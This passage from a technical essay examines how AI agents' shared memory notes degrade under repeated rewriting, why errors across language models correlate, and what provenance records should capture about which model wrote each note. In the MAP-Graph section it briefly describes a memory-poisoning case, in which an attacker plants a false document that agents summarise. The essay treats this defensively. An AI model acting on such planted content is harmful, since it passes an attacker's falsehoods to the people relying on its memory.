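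Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found shared errors on a much larger scale. They looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered incorrectly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. These are rates of agreement rather than correlations, so they can't be used in the formula.

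Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. Pairs of accurate models did too, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. The models are now old, but this pattern suggests that shared errors will not disappear as models improve. Models with different names can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

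Studies of models that judge text do report correlations that fit the formula. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

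Knowing a model's family helps only modestly in predicting which errors overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product labels for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The Fermi study found no clear difference between the two.

The correlation also depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of future events and found a correlation of 0.742 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. Any two forecasters' errors would correlate somewhat, since a surprising outcome increases the error of both, but the typical correlation between people is only 0.1 to 0.3. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between deviations by Claude and Gemini was only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a group of other models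 averaged 0.90.

Open-ended writing may produce fewer shared errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) found major errors in 150 passages machine-translated from Pali, an ancient Indian language, and in 132 of them only one model had made a major error. But this count covers only translations that had already stood out as unusual, so it could miss less conspicuous mistakes that several models shared. Notes are closer in form to translations than to multiple-choice answers, but some answer questions that are nearly multiple-choice, such as "which library should I use?"

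Recording which model wrote each note doesn't help detect a mistake that every model makes, such as the overuse of NumPy. To isolate agreement specific to a pair of models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway, and counts only the agreement beyond that. A similar calculation for notes would show how much to discount agreement between particular models. Without one, a system that discounts agreement only between notes by the same model will still give too much weight to agreement between different models.

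### Counting the same evidence twice

Engineers who combine reports from several sensors have a related problem. Suppose radar station A sends its estimate of an aircraft's position to station B, which combines the estimate with its own measurement and sends the result back. If A treats this result as new information, it counts its own measurement twice and underestimates the error in its position estimate. To prevent this, the stations can record which measurements went into each estimate, or combine estimates by a cautious rule that allows for an unknown overlap.

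The same can happen in a shared memory. A model reads the note about library X, uses the library successfully and writes another note recommending it. If the notes carry different models' names, they look like independent findings. Only a record of what the second model had read would reveal the connection. When several models summarise the same trajectory, their notes also all come from a single trial.

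Renewing a note adds evidence only if the agent checks something again, as GitHub's agents are supposed to do with the cited code.

### Rewriting as a chain of learners

Consolidation is another reason to know which models worked on a note. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish mathematically analyzed iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from what the previous one produced. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible belief before seeing any evidence. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, picks a belief at random according to the updated probabilities, and uses that belief to produce the evidence for the next learner. If all the learners have the same prior, the probability that a learner picks a given belief approaches that belief's prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever the first learner believed.

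If a learner's beliefs already follow the prior, and it produces evidence in the way the next learner expects, the next learner's posterior gives the correct probability that each belief produced the evidence. When the next learner picks a belief from that posterior, its beliefs also follow the prior, so once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. The chain will reach the prior from any starting point as long as no belief is impossible to leave.

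In the date example, let A mean that an office puts the month first and B that it puts the day first. The office in question uses B. The rewriting model's prior for A is 0.8, perhaps because month-first dates were common in its training data, and a note names the right convention with probability 0.9. If the note names B, the rewriter's posterior for B is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

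If the note mistakenly names A, the posterior for B is 0.02/0.74 ≈ 0.03. The original note names B with probability 0.9, so the chance that the rewriter settles on B is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.63. It then writes a new note, which again names the convention it believes in with probability 0.9. After *t* rewrites, the chance that B survives is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532ᵗ,

which is about 0.43 after two rewrites and 0.23 after five, and tends towards 0.2.

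Each of these rewriters updates its belief correctly on the evidence it has, and a probability of 0.2 may even be a reasonable guess for an office it knows nothing about. But a memory is most useful when it records something the model would not have guessed, and that is what rewriting is most likely to remove. After five rewrites, the outcome depends almost entirely on the rewriter's prior, so the name of the first writer explains very little of it.

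This calculation assumes that every rewriter has the same prior, knows how reliable notes are, and sees only the latest version. If the models have different priors, the most recent rewriters have the most influence. If each rewriter instead works from the original evidence, and that evidence is as reliable as the first note, the chance of B stays at 0.63 no matter how many times models redo the lesson.

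The result also changes if each rewriter picks the likeliest belief. With a posterior of 0.69, it accepts every note, whether the note names A or B. Its prior then has no effect, and the only errors come from the 10% of notes that are wrong. The chance of B is 0.90 after one rewrite, 0.82 after two and 0.66 after five, and it approaches 0.5 with further rewrites. But if the prior for A is above 0.9, the rewriter rejects even a note that names B, and the correct convention disappears at the first rewrite. Two models with fairly similar priors can therefore treat the same note in opposite ways.

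### Telephone games with language models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested how texts change when language models pass them along a chain. They started with 20 texts written by people and ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of text, model and instruction. They used six models, and the instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. In the main experiment, every step of a chain used the same model.

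The researchers looked for attractors, the values towards which length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity drifted, rather than assume that language models have priors as people do. They fitted a straight line, final value = *I* + *s* × initial value. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to *I*/(1 − *s*), and the strength of the pull is 1 − *s*. The date example has the same form, with *I* = 0.094 and *s* = 0.532 for each rewrite, so repeated rewriting leads to 0.2.

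Every combination of model, instruction and text property had an attractor, whose position varied between models. For example, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them. The pull was weakest when the models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they could continue it freely. A single rewrite could also be misleading. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first version was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's.

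The models in these experiments are old, and Perez and colleagues measured general features of the text rather than whether it preserved a fact. Their results support the idea that repeated rewriting can produce text characteristic of the rewriter, but they don't show that a date convention would be lost. They are also a reason to give a consolidating model narrow instructions. "Merge these notes and extract general lessons" leaves it much more freedom than "rephrase this note without changing its meaning".

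### Memories that get worse with each update

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested consolidation directly in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Most of their experiments used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The model saw correct solutions while it built its memory, so wrong solutions could not have caused the loss.

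On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had proved able to solve, its accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten passes. Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved favours the condition without memory, but it can't explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth. In the best-known version of the experiment, accuracy on 19 puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the failure rate.)

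To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated the memory after each puzzle. The table shows its accuracy on 50 new puzzles after 400 updates. Without memory, it scored 38.6%.

| Update rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries only, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
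| Add entries only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solutions as code, without consolidation | 76.6% |

Rewriting was the worst option, though the difference between the first two rows is about the size of the usual variation between runs. The 20-point improvement from hiding the old entries is more striking. It fits the idea of a chain, since each new lesson then depends on the puzzle alone and not on earlier lessons. However, hiding the entries did not help when the model processed eight puzzles at a time, and it left the memory full of duplicates. Format may explain part of the last gap in the table. When the unconsolidated solutions were in ordinary language instead of code, the score was 70.4%, almost the same as with separately written lessons.

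Another experiment used a different rewriter. GPT-5.4 wrote a memory of ten entries of advice for simulated household tasks, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then rewrote it 200 times, each time using summaries of six additional successful attempts. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test tasks with the original memory but 22 after the last rewrite, only three more than with no memory. Two smaller models did best with the memory after 20 rewrites, but by the last rewrite their scores were the same as, or close to, their scores with no memory.

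The final memory had 38 entries, and 21 of them began with advice to light up the target with a desk lamp, which was relevant to only eight of the test tasks. Two other entries were identical. The memory had also lost the useful advice that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. Someone who counted the entries might think the lamp rule had strong support, when one model had just repeated it. A label naming only GPT-5.4 would correctly identify the first author but not the model that produced the damaged text.

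Capable models have this problem too, though a stronger rewriter might have done better. Zhang and colleagues gave four capable models full control over their own memories and tested them on 50 puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, 80% at its best and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, still above its score without memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% but ended at 18%. Comparing the final score with the best one exaggerates the decline, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. But DeepSeek's final score was also well below its score without memory.

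This last result goes beyond what the chain of learners predicts. If rewriting only brought notes closer to the model's own assumptions, a model reading them should do about as well as it does with no memory. A model that does worse must be following errors the rewriting introduced. In one run, GPT-5.4 read failed attempts and invented a rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, which did not apply to any of the puzzles. It then stored two versions of the rule among its five entries.

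In other cases, rewriting removed the detail that made a note usable. GPT-5-mini repeatedly rewrote a lesson about recolouring the largest object in a grid. The first version mentioned "max size", but after 50 rewrites the lesson referred only to the maximum of some "numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell which attribute to measure. Better instructions to the reader recovered only part of such losses. With one damaged memory, an automatic prompt search raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3% by finding a prompt with instructions to treat the memory as a tentative hint.

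### Keeping the original trajectory

If rewriting can change a note this much, a record of authorship should include every model that rewrote it, in order. Zhang and colleagues saved a copy of their puzzle memory after each update and marked every entry as kept, new or merged, with pointers to the entries it came from. They could then trace one strategy through several versions and see that it had lost its instructions for mirroring objects. If the entries also named the models that rewrote them, an engineer could check whether one model was responsible for similar losses elsewhere.

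A list of rewriters can help locate the damage, but restoring missing information requires the original trajectory, or at least an earlier version of the note. Zhang and colleagues found that unmerged records were often better than consolidated lessons even for everyday use. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 90% of the time when its prompt contained all the records, and 58% to 79% of the time with three consolidation methods that had no access to the correct answers. There were exceptions. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one consolidated memory and at most 70% with any selection of records.

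These records also reflected a writer's influence. For AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B had summarised every trajectory in prose, so the experiment compared separate summaries with merged ones. Such a summary needs its own author label, and it can't replace the full trajectory if the summarising model left something out. Even a complete trajectory preserves the actor's habits, and in Liu's experiment the preference for long answers had a larger effect when no model had condensed them.

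Trajectories also take up space, may contain private data and soon become too numerous to fit in a prompt. But the system can give the reader a short note and keep the trajectory outside the prompt to check or rewrite the note.

When a model rewrites the notes, it seems better to give it many trajectories at once than to update the memory after every task. In ten repetitions of the test on 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% with a memory built from all the puzzles together and 55.8% with one updated step by step. In the longer experiment, updating after every 32 puzzles gave 59.0% and updating after each one gave 43.2%, but keeping the solutions themselves gave 76.6%.

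If several rounds of consolidation reduced the date note to "validate the dates", a model with access to the original run could still recover the comparison with the order numbers.

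## What a record of authorship would contain

A note's provenance record should include the original trajectory and a list of the models that rewrote the note. Several memory products and research systems already keep provenance records, but usually to trace a fact to its source document or conversation, which a system can record in full without naming any model.

### Evidence, supplier and wording

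Someone who asks where a note came from may want to know what evidence supports it, who or what supplied that evidence, or which model put the lesson into words. For the date note, the evidence is the sales files, which the regional offices supplied, and the trajectory of the failed import, which the company's import agent supplied. The strong model wrote the words "then check".

Suppose the company stores this record with the note:

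> Evidence: import run 311, sales files from Leeds and Boston. Supplied by: the two offices and the import agent. Recorded: 11 March.

With this record, an engineer can open the files and confirm that the two offices write dates differently. If Boston withdraws its file, the engineer can find every note that depends on it. But the record doesn't show which model left the check unexplained. The name "import agent" doesn't identify the model, because the agent had the same name when it ran on the strong model in March and on the cheaper one in April.

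The memory company Zep (2026) describes a careful system with the same gap. In its example, an agent looks up a patient and retrieves the sentence "Patient has a penicillin allergy," which combines a hospital record, a laboratory report and a remark the patient typed into a chat. A doctor would trust the hospital record more than the remark, but the sentence would read the same whichever it came from. Zep therefore keeps every source word for word and links each fact to all the sources that contributed to it. If "J. Smith" and "John Smith" turn out to be one person, the merged entry keeps the links from both. Deleting a source removes a fact only if no other source supports it.

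A language model extracts these facts, and Zep's account doesn't mention recording which model. Suppose an earlier extraction model tended to turn "may be allergic" into "is allergic". A doctor could follow the links from any one fact to the patient's original words, but the links wouldn't show an engineer which other facts the same model had extracted.

### A standard vocabulary

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a file or a note. An activity is a process that uses or generates entities, such as an import run. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, so the term isn't limited to AI agents. Derivation links an entity to an earlier one it was made from, and attribution links an entity to the agent responsible for it.

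In PROV's terms, the trajectory of run 311 is an entity. Writing the note is an activity that used the trajectory and generated another entity, the note. The note derives from the trajectory, and attribution links the note to an agent. PROV doesn't specify which agent that should be. The company, the import agent and the strong model all qualify, so two systems can both follow the standard even if only one names a model.

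Derivation also differs from support. A note saying that every office puts the month first would derive from the sales files even though the files would contradict it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, therefore adds "support" and "contradict" to the relations it takes from PROV. A program can log derivation automatically, but someone has to compare two entities' contents to decide whether one supports the other.

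*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to agents that run on language models. It treats each call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. The model's entry gives its name, type, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Attribution links the response to the AI agent rather than to the model, so an engineer who wants to identify the model has to find the call that generated the response, then look up which model it used. If a company copies its notes to another system with their attributions but without the records of the calls, the copies won't include the models' names.

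Souza and colleagues' software collects this information through a wrapper around each call. It records only an identifier and a name for the agent, although their scheme has room for the version of the agent's code and tools. They applied the software to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where GPT-4o helps choose the settings for each layer, partly based on its earlier choices, so one bad decision can affect many later layers. Their evaluation shows that the software can connect a decision to its prompt and model, but it doesn't measure whether this helps people find mistakes faster.

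### An agent's name is not a model's version

The survey lists what each memory write should record: the source type, the time, the authoring agent, the supporting evidence, the operation that transformed it, a confidence level and the update history. It also recommends keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions separate. In the date note, "some offices put the day first" would be an extracted fact, while "use library X" is an inference from one successful run. This list is the fullest among the designs discussed here, but "authoring agent" is as ambiguous as "the import agent".

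*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a system built by an overlapping group of researchers, uses such records to decide what agents may do. Each entry has an identifier, its content, an owner, a visibility setting, references to its sources and parent entries, an optional trust label and room for other metadata. A "written by" link connects the entry to an agent, defined as a role in a workflow, such as planner or reviewer. The references matter most when a summary doesn't show where its information came from. If an attacker plants a false document, one agent takes notes on it and another summarises the notes, the summary may not look suspicious. MAP-Graph follows the references back to the document and can block a risky action based on the summary.

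The system multiplies several factors to get a trust score between 0 and 1. Suppose a note's source has a trust of 0.9 and a summary contributes a factor of 0.87. The writer's reliability defaults to 0.95. Leaving aside a small bonus for highly trusted sources, the score is 0.9 × 0.87 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74, which is above the 0.60 needed for an ordinary action but below the 0.85 needed for a high-risk one. If the company knew that this writer deserved only 0.75, the score would fall to about 0.59, too low even for an ordinary action. But as long as every writer keeps the default, the factor lowers all scores by the same proportion and can't change which note ranks higher.

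In a test on 2,700 synthetic tasks, MAP-Graph reached 95.0% task success, compared with 74.7% for a baseline that stored similar information on each entry but didn't follow the chain of references. Success is a lenient measure, because any cautious response counts when the system shouldn't allow an action. MAP-Graph gave exactly the right response in 72.7% of cases. The main experiment ran every agent on Qwen2.5-7B, and the follow-up tests also used one model at a time. The results therefore support recording a note's ancestry but provide no evidence about recording which model wrote it.

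Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ask whether a note still applies when an agent returns to a project that others have changed. Their example is a travel plan that names a hotel the team has since replaced. Each entry has a receipt for its source, a validity period, the task it serves, links to whatever it depends on and a marker showing whether something has replaced it. Each entry also lists the people and roles allowed to use it, which describes its readers rather than its writer. Xiong and colleagues stress that a provenance check doesn't prove an entry true or current. For example, a check could show that a booking confirmation is genuine even though the hotel has since cancelled the booking.

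*Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that standardises internet protocols, and it has no official standing. Under the proposal, every version of an entry must identify the actor responsible and include provenance. Any change to the provenance creates a new version, so nobody can remove it without leaving a record.

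The draft is much stricter about embeddings, the vectors used for search. It requires the provider, model and revision for each set of vectors, because vectors from incompatible models can't be compared. Its description of provenance for the notes themselves doesn't require these details, although a developer could record the model under "generation activity". The difference is understandable, since mixing incompatible embedding models makes search results meaningless, while having one model read another's notes may do no harm.

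| Design | Evidence | Party named | Model that wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Wang and colleagues | Source type and supporting evidence | Authoring agent | Not listed |
| Souza and colleagues | Inputs to each call and tool | Agent's identifier and name | Name, provider and settings, in the record of the call |
| MAP-Graph | Sources and parent entries | Role in the workflow | No separate field |
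| TRACE | Source receipt and dependencies | People and roles allowed to use the entry | No separate field |
| Infantado and Leroux | Source, evidence and parent version | Actor | No separate field for notes, but required for embeddings |
| Zep | Every contributing source | Tags on the sources | Not mentioned |

Only PROV-AGENT reliably leads to a model, and even there the exact version is available only if the model's name includes it.

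### Which model counts as the author

Adding a field called "model" to the other designs would not be enough, because it is often unclear which model should go in it.

If the strong model runs the import and another model summarises the trajectory, the note combines the first model's choice of library X with the second model's wording and omissions. The record needs separate fields for the actor and the writer, as Ma and colleagues' experiment showed, even when both contain the same name. It also needs a field for any model that judged the attempt or selected what to keep, since the preference for long answers in Liu's experiment came from an evaluator.

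When a model merges three notes into one, it is the author of the new wording, but the ideas may come from any of the three. Zep keeps the source links from all sides of a merge, and the same approach works for authors, but a plain list of names would omit who did what and in which order. The record has to include both because later rewriters tend to have more influence. It shouldn't divide the credit into percentages, since nobody has a sound way to calculate each model's share of a merged sentence.

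The same weights can also run under different instructions. ReasoningBank, for example, has separate instructions for successes and failures, so one model produces two kinds of note. An engineer who compared two models' notes without knowing their instructions could mistake the effect of a prompt for a tendency of the model. Temperature probably matters less, judging by Sun and colleagues' tests with different sampling settings. Whether a model with a new prompt counts as the same author depends on what the engineer wants to find out, and recording the model and the instructions separately lets the engineer group notes by either.

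Finally, a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Companies often offer a general name that points to their latest version, so a note labelled with that name may come from any version it has pointed to. The differences can be large. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether certain numbers were prime fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. A record should therefore contain the name the system requested, the exact version if the provider returns one, and the time. If the provider later discloses when it switched versions, the time is enough to sort the notes by version.

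### The date note after a merge

Suppose the memory bank has acquired three notes about dates. The strong model wrote the first after its own run. The cheaper model read that note, imported the next batch and wrote the second. Then a third model summarised the strong model's original run and spelled out the comparison with the order numbers. A fourth model now merges the three notes. Its entry could have this record:

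```
text: Some offices write the day first and others write the month first.
      Set the date format for each office. Then sort ambiguous dates by
      order number and check that the dates never go backwards.
```

operation:        merge
model requested:  merge-model-latest
model returned:   merge-model-2026-06-02
instructions:     merge prompt, version 5
time:             2026-07-01 09:14 UTC
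stamped by:       memory service

made from:
  note 1
    writer:         strong-model-2026-02-10
    actor:          strong-model-2026-02-10
    trajectory:     run 311
    notes read:     none
    success check:  dates compared with order numbers
  note 2
    writer:         cheap-model-2026-01-15
    actor:          cheap-model-2026-01-15
    trajectory:     run 412
    notes read:     note 1
    success check:  no error message
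  note 3
    writer:         third-model-2026-03-20
    actor:          strong-model-2026-02-10
    trajectory:     run 311
    notes read:     none
    success check:  dates compared with order numbers
```

Without the record, three models seem to support the merged note. The record shows that notes 1 and 3 describe the same run, and that the model that wrote note 2 had already read note 1. Run 412 adds little anyway, because the cheaper model only looked for an error message. The advice therefore rests on one good independent run.

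Separate fields for actor and writer also let an engineer search for different problems. If the strong model tends to leave out checks when it writes, a search by writer finds note 1 and the merged entry derived from it. If the problem is that the strong model habitually uses library X, a search by actor finds note 3 as well.

The record doesn't show which sentence came from which note. The last sentence probably came from note 3, but confirming that would require linking each sentence to its source, and the next rewrite could merge the sentences. A sensible compromise is to keep the old notes and compare them when someone needs to know where a sentence came from.

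The system can store most of this information in a log, and the entry can carry a short identifier that points to it. The reader's prompt then doesn't get longer, whether or not the company decides to show the reader a name.

### Who can vouch for the name

The simplest way to label a note would be to have the model sign it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call this a declared record and consider it the weakest kind because it relies on the agent's own report. A model can state its name only if its training or prompt supplied it, and training data full of other models' answers can supply the wrong name. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that the model often called itself ChatGPT. An inferred record, such as a classifier's guess about who wrote the text, doesn't depend on the model's own report, but the classifier can't identify an author that isn't on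 its list.

A better source is the runtime, the program that calls the model and receives the response. It can label each note with the name of the model it requested, as the wrapper in PROV-AGENT does, so the model never has to identify itself. In the survey's terms, this is an instrumented record.

The runtime can record which model it requested, but not necessarily which model answered. Many companies resell access to models that others developed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of 31 commercial services offering Llama models with the output of the weights that Meta had released. The output of 11 services followed a different distribution. This doesn't prove that the sellers substituted another model, since compressing the weights to save money can also change the output. Either way, the label "Llama" would have been an incomplete description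 of what wrote the text. The version name returned with a response has the same weakness, because the seller supplies it. An operator that runs a model on its own machines can identify it more reliably by recording a digest of the weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does.

Someone could also alter a correct label later. The survey distinguishes ordinary logs from tamper-evident ones, in which a change leaves a trace, and from attested ones, in which a party vouches for the record. None of the descriptions of agent systems it reviewed established either protection. Ordinary logs are acceptable when engineers debug their own system, but not when an outside auditor must rely on a log the audited company controls. Signing every trajectory could expose private content, so Wang and colleagues suggest that signing only the structure of the record may be enough.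 This would reveal a deleted or reordered step without disclosing its text. Infantado and Leroux's draft allows a signed statement of the actor's identity but doesn't require one. A valid signature shows only that the label hasn't changed, not that it was correct.

A correct label also doesn't establish an author effect, because a log can't show what another writer would have written. The survey points out that more detailed logging can't establish that one thing influenced another, but repeating the run with something changed can. It therefore advises developers of auditable agents to spend their budget on making runs replayable rather than on finer logs. For a memory, that means keeping the trajectory and the writing instructions so that an engineer can repeat the writing step with a second model.

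### Labels on code and media

Programmers have gone further in recording models by name. Agent Trace, a draft specification that the makers of the code editor Cursor published in January 2026, lets a tool record whether a person, an AI system or both wrote a range of lines in a file, and it has a field for the model's identifier. The developers of the Linux kernel ask contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the name of the AI tool and the version of the model. Only a person may add the separate line that certifies the right to submit the code. The two lines distinguish who is responsible for the code from which model helped write it, a distinction that a single "author" or "actor" field in a memory does not make.

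Skills that contain scripts could adopt either convention with little change. Both conventions suit prose notes less well, because a consolidating model may rewrite every line at once, and a label on a range of lines is useful only while those lines remain.

California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and a unique identifier, which is close to what a memory would need. The requirement doesn't cover text, so a company that stores its agents' notes without naming a model doesn't break this rule.

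### Is the record worth keeping?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the classic argument against keeping track of where beliefs come from. In *Change in View* (1986), he argued that people have limited room in their minds and shouldn't fill it with trivial matters, including the grounds for most of their beliefs. People usually forget why they came to believe something, and he thought they could reasonably go on believing it unless they had positive evidence that their reasons were bad. By this argument, a memory should include the lesson about dates but not how it was learned.

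Storage space is a weak basis for this objection, since a million notes with a one-kilobyte record each would need about a gigabyte for the records. Prompt space is scarcer. A 150-token record for each of five retrieved notes would add 750 tokens, though a system can avoid this by keeping the records in a log. Maintenance and privacy are more serious problems. According to Zep, it is easy to store a link when the system first writes a fact, but hard to keep the links correct as facts merge and change. The survey adds that detailed records are laborious to annotate and may contain confidential documents or passwords.

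The reply to Harman comes from artificial intelligence research that predates his book. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the justifications for each of its beliefs. When it drops an assumption, it finds the beliefs that depended on it and withdraws those that have no other justification. Without these links, a program would have to re-examine all its beliefs or risk keeping conclusions that were no longer justified. Zep's rule for deleting sources works in much the same way.

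Xiong and colleagues relate TRACE to Doyle's idea, and their results give some indication of when it helps. On tasks where a later event undermined an old entry without mentioning it, TRACE scored 52.3% with a Qwen model, compared with 30.0% for the best of the other methods in the main comparison. Without the step that looks for such hidden conflicts, its score fell to 26.5%. On tasks where updates openly replaced old information, TRACE had no consistent advantage. It also used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the less token-intensive methods, because a model had to look for the conflicts. On a smaller set of tasks, a method that revised the memory at the time of writing scored 80.6%, against 58.9% for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens. Following recorded links takes fewer tokens than discovering unrecorded ones. MAP-Graph, which mostly follows links that the system has already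 recorded, used about 4,800 tokens per task, slightly fewer than an ordinary shared memory.

These results support recording evidence and dependencies, but only partly support recording model names. The sales files are what make the date note's advice true, so "the strong model wrote this" is not a justification for the note in Doyle's sense. The name is more like a background assumption that this writer doesn't leave out necessary checks. If an engineer finds that the assumption is false, the label identifies the notes that relied on it. The label is useful in this way only if someone discovers a fault that the model repeats across its notes.

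Parts of the record can wait until someone needs them. As long as the trajectory survives, an engineer can check later whether the files support the note, or have another model rewrite it. But the engineer can't reliably work out in July which version a general model name referred to in March, or which notes were in the agent's prompt at the time. The runtime has both pieces of information when it saves the note, although the version will be wrong if a seller has substituted a different one.

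## Correcting for the author

An accurate record identifies the model that wrote a note. To correct the note, a company also has to know how that model's advice tends to differ from good advice. A simple equation shows when the notes themselves can supply this information. If author *a* recommends a number *y* for task *t*, then

*y*(*t*, *a*) = θ(*t*) + *b*(*a*) + noise.

Here θ(*t*) is the best recommendation for the task, *b*(*a*) is the author's bias, and the noise is the variation among notes that the same author might write about the same task.

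### What the notes can reveal

Suppose each note recommends how many rows to check by hand after importing an office's sales file. Model A recommends 15 rows too many and model B five too many, but the company knows neither these biases nor the best numbers. Without noise, the notes would look like this:

| Office | Best number of rows | A's note | B's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 20 | 35 | 25 |
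| Boston | 35 | 50 | – |
| York | 25 | – | 30 |

If the company had only A's notes, it would see 35 for Leeds and 50 for Boston. Those notes would fit best numbers of 20 and 35 with a bias of 15 just as well as best numbers of 35 and 50 with no bias. More notes by A wouldn't help, because each would include A's bias. The company could still learn that Boston needs 15 more rows than Leeds, since the bias raises both numbers equally.

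B's note about Leeds shows that A recommends ten more rows than B for the same office. The company can now compare Boston and York, which have no author in common. A recommends 50 rows for Boston, and B recommends 30 for York. Adding ten to B's number puts it on A's scale, which shrinks the gap from 20 rows to the correct ten. Without author labels, nobody would know which notes to adjust.

Even with labels, the best numbers remain unknown. For example, 30, 45 and 35 would fit all four notes if A's bias were +5 and B's were −5. A third author would add a third unknown bias. Averaging the two notes about Leeds gives 30, which is still ten too many because both models are too cautious.

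Finding a shared bias requires information from outside the notes. For example, the company could import a Leeds file with known dates and find that checking 20 rows is enough. It would then know both biases and could reduce Boston's 50 to 35 and York's 30 to 25 without a trial at either office. This may be the most valuable use of an author label, because it lets the company apply a correction learned from tasks with known answers to tasks without them.

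The correction works only if the bias stays the same from task to task. If A multiplied the best number by 1.75 instead of adding 15, it would still recommend 35 rows in its note about Leeds, but its recommendation of 50 for Boston would mean that the best number there was about 29. Amplifying found that a model's top choice often depended on the other technology in the project, which suggests that real biases vary.

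Noise is a further difficulty. If each model's notes vary with a standard deviation of ten rows, the difference between A's and B's notes on one office has a standard deviation of about 14, which is more than the difference the company wants to measure. The company would need notes by both models on eight offices to bring the standard error down to five.

### How MemCollab compares attempts

Chang and colleagues' MemCollab system has several models attempt the same tasks and checks the attempts against known answers. For mathematics, it built its memory from 1,000 problems in each dataset and used another 500 for testing.

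For each problem, the system prefers the strongest model's attempt if it is correct or if every model fails. Otherwise, it prefers a correct attempt from another model, chosen at random if there are several.

A model then compares the preferred attempt with each of the others and writes rules of the form "When …, enforce …; avoid …". By default the strongest model does this too. Its instructions forbid numbers and details from the problem in the rules. In one example, a model treated dependent events as independent in a probability problem, while the preferred attempt worked through the cases. An agent that had made the same mistake on a similar problem solved it with the help of the resulting rule.

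Each rule carries a task category and two model labels, one for the preferred attempt and one for the attempt it was compared with. When a reader gets a new problem, a classifier assigns the problem to a category and subcategory. The system keeps the matching rules that have the reader's name on either label. It then finds the three most similar earlier problems that still have rules left and puts up to three rules from each into the reader's prompt.

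The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. In the last column, each smaller model shared a memory with Qwen2.5-32B, and the 32B model shared one with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reader | No memory | Rules from comparing its own attempts | MemCollab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 67.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.8 | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7 | 45.0 | 53.9 |

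For Qwen2.5-7B, comparing two of its own attempts produced 10.4 of the 14.5 points that MemCollab added, so much of the benefit came from making comparisons and didn't require a second model. The remaining 4.1 points could come from cancelling the models' biases, from learning from a stronger model's attempts, or from having a stronger model write the rules. The choice of writer may matter, since Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on HumanEval when it wrote the rules itself. With the 32B model's rules, its HumanEval score was only 1.1 points higher than with comparisons of its own attempts alone.

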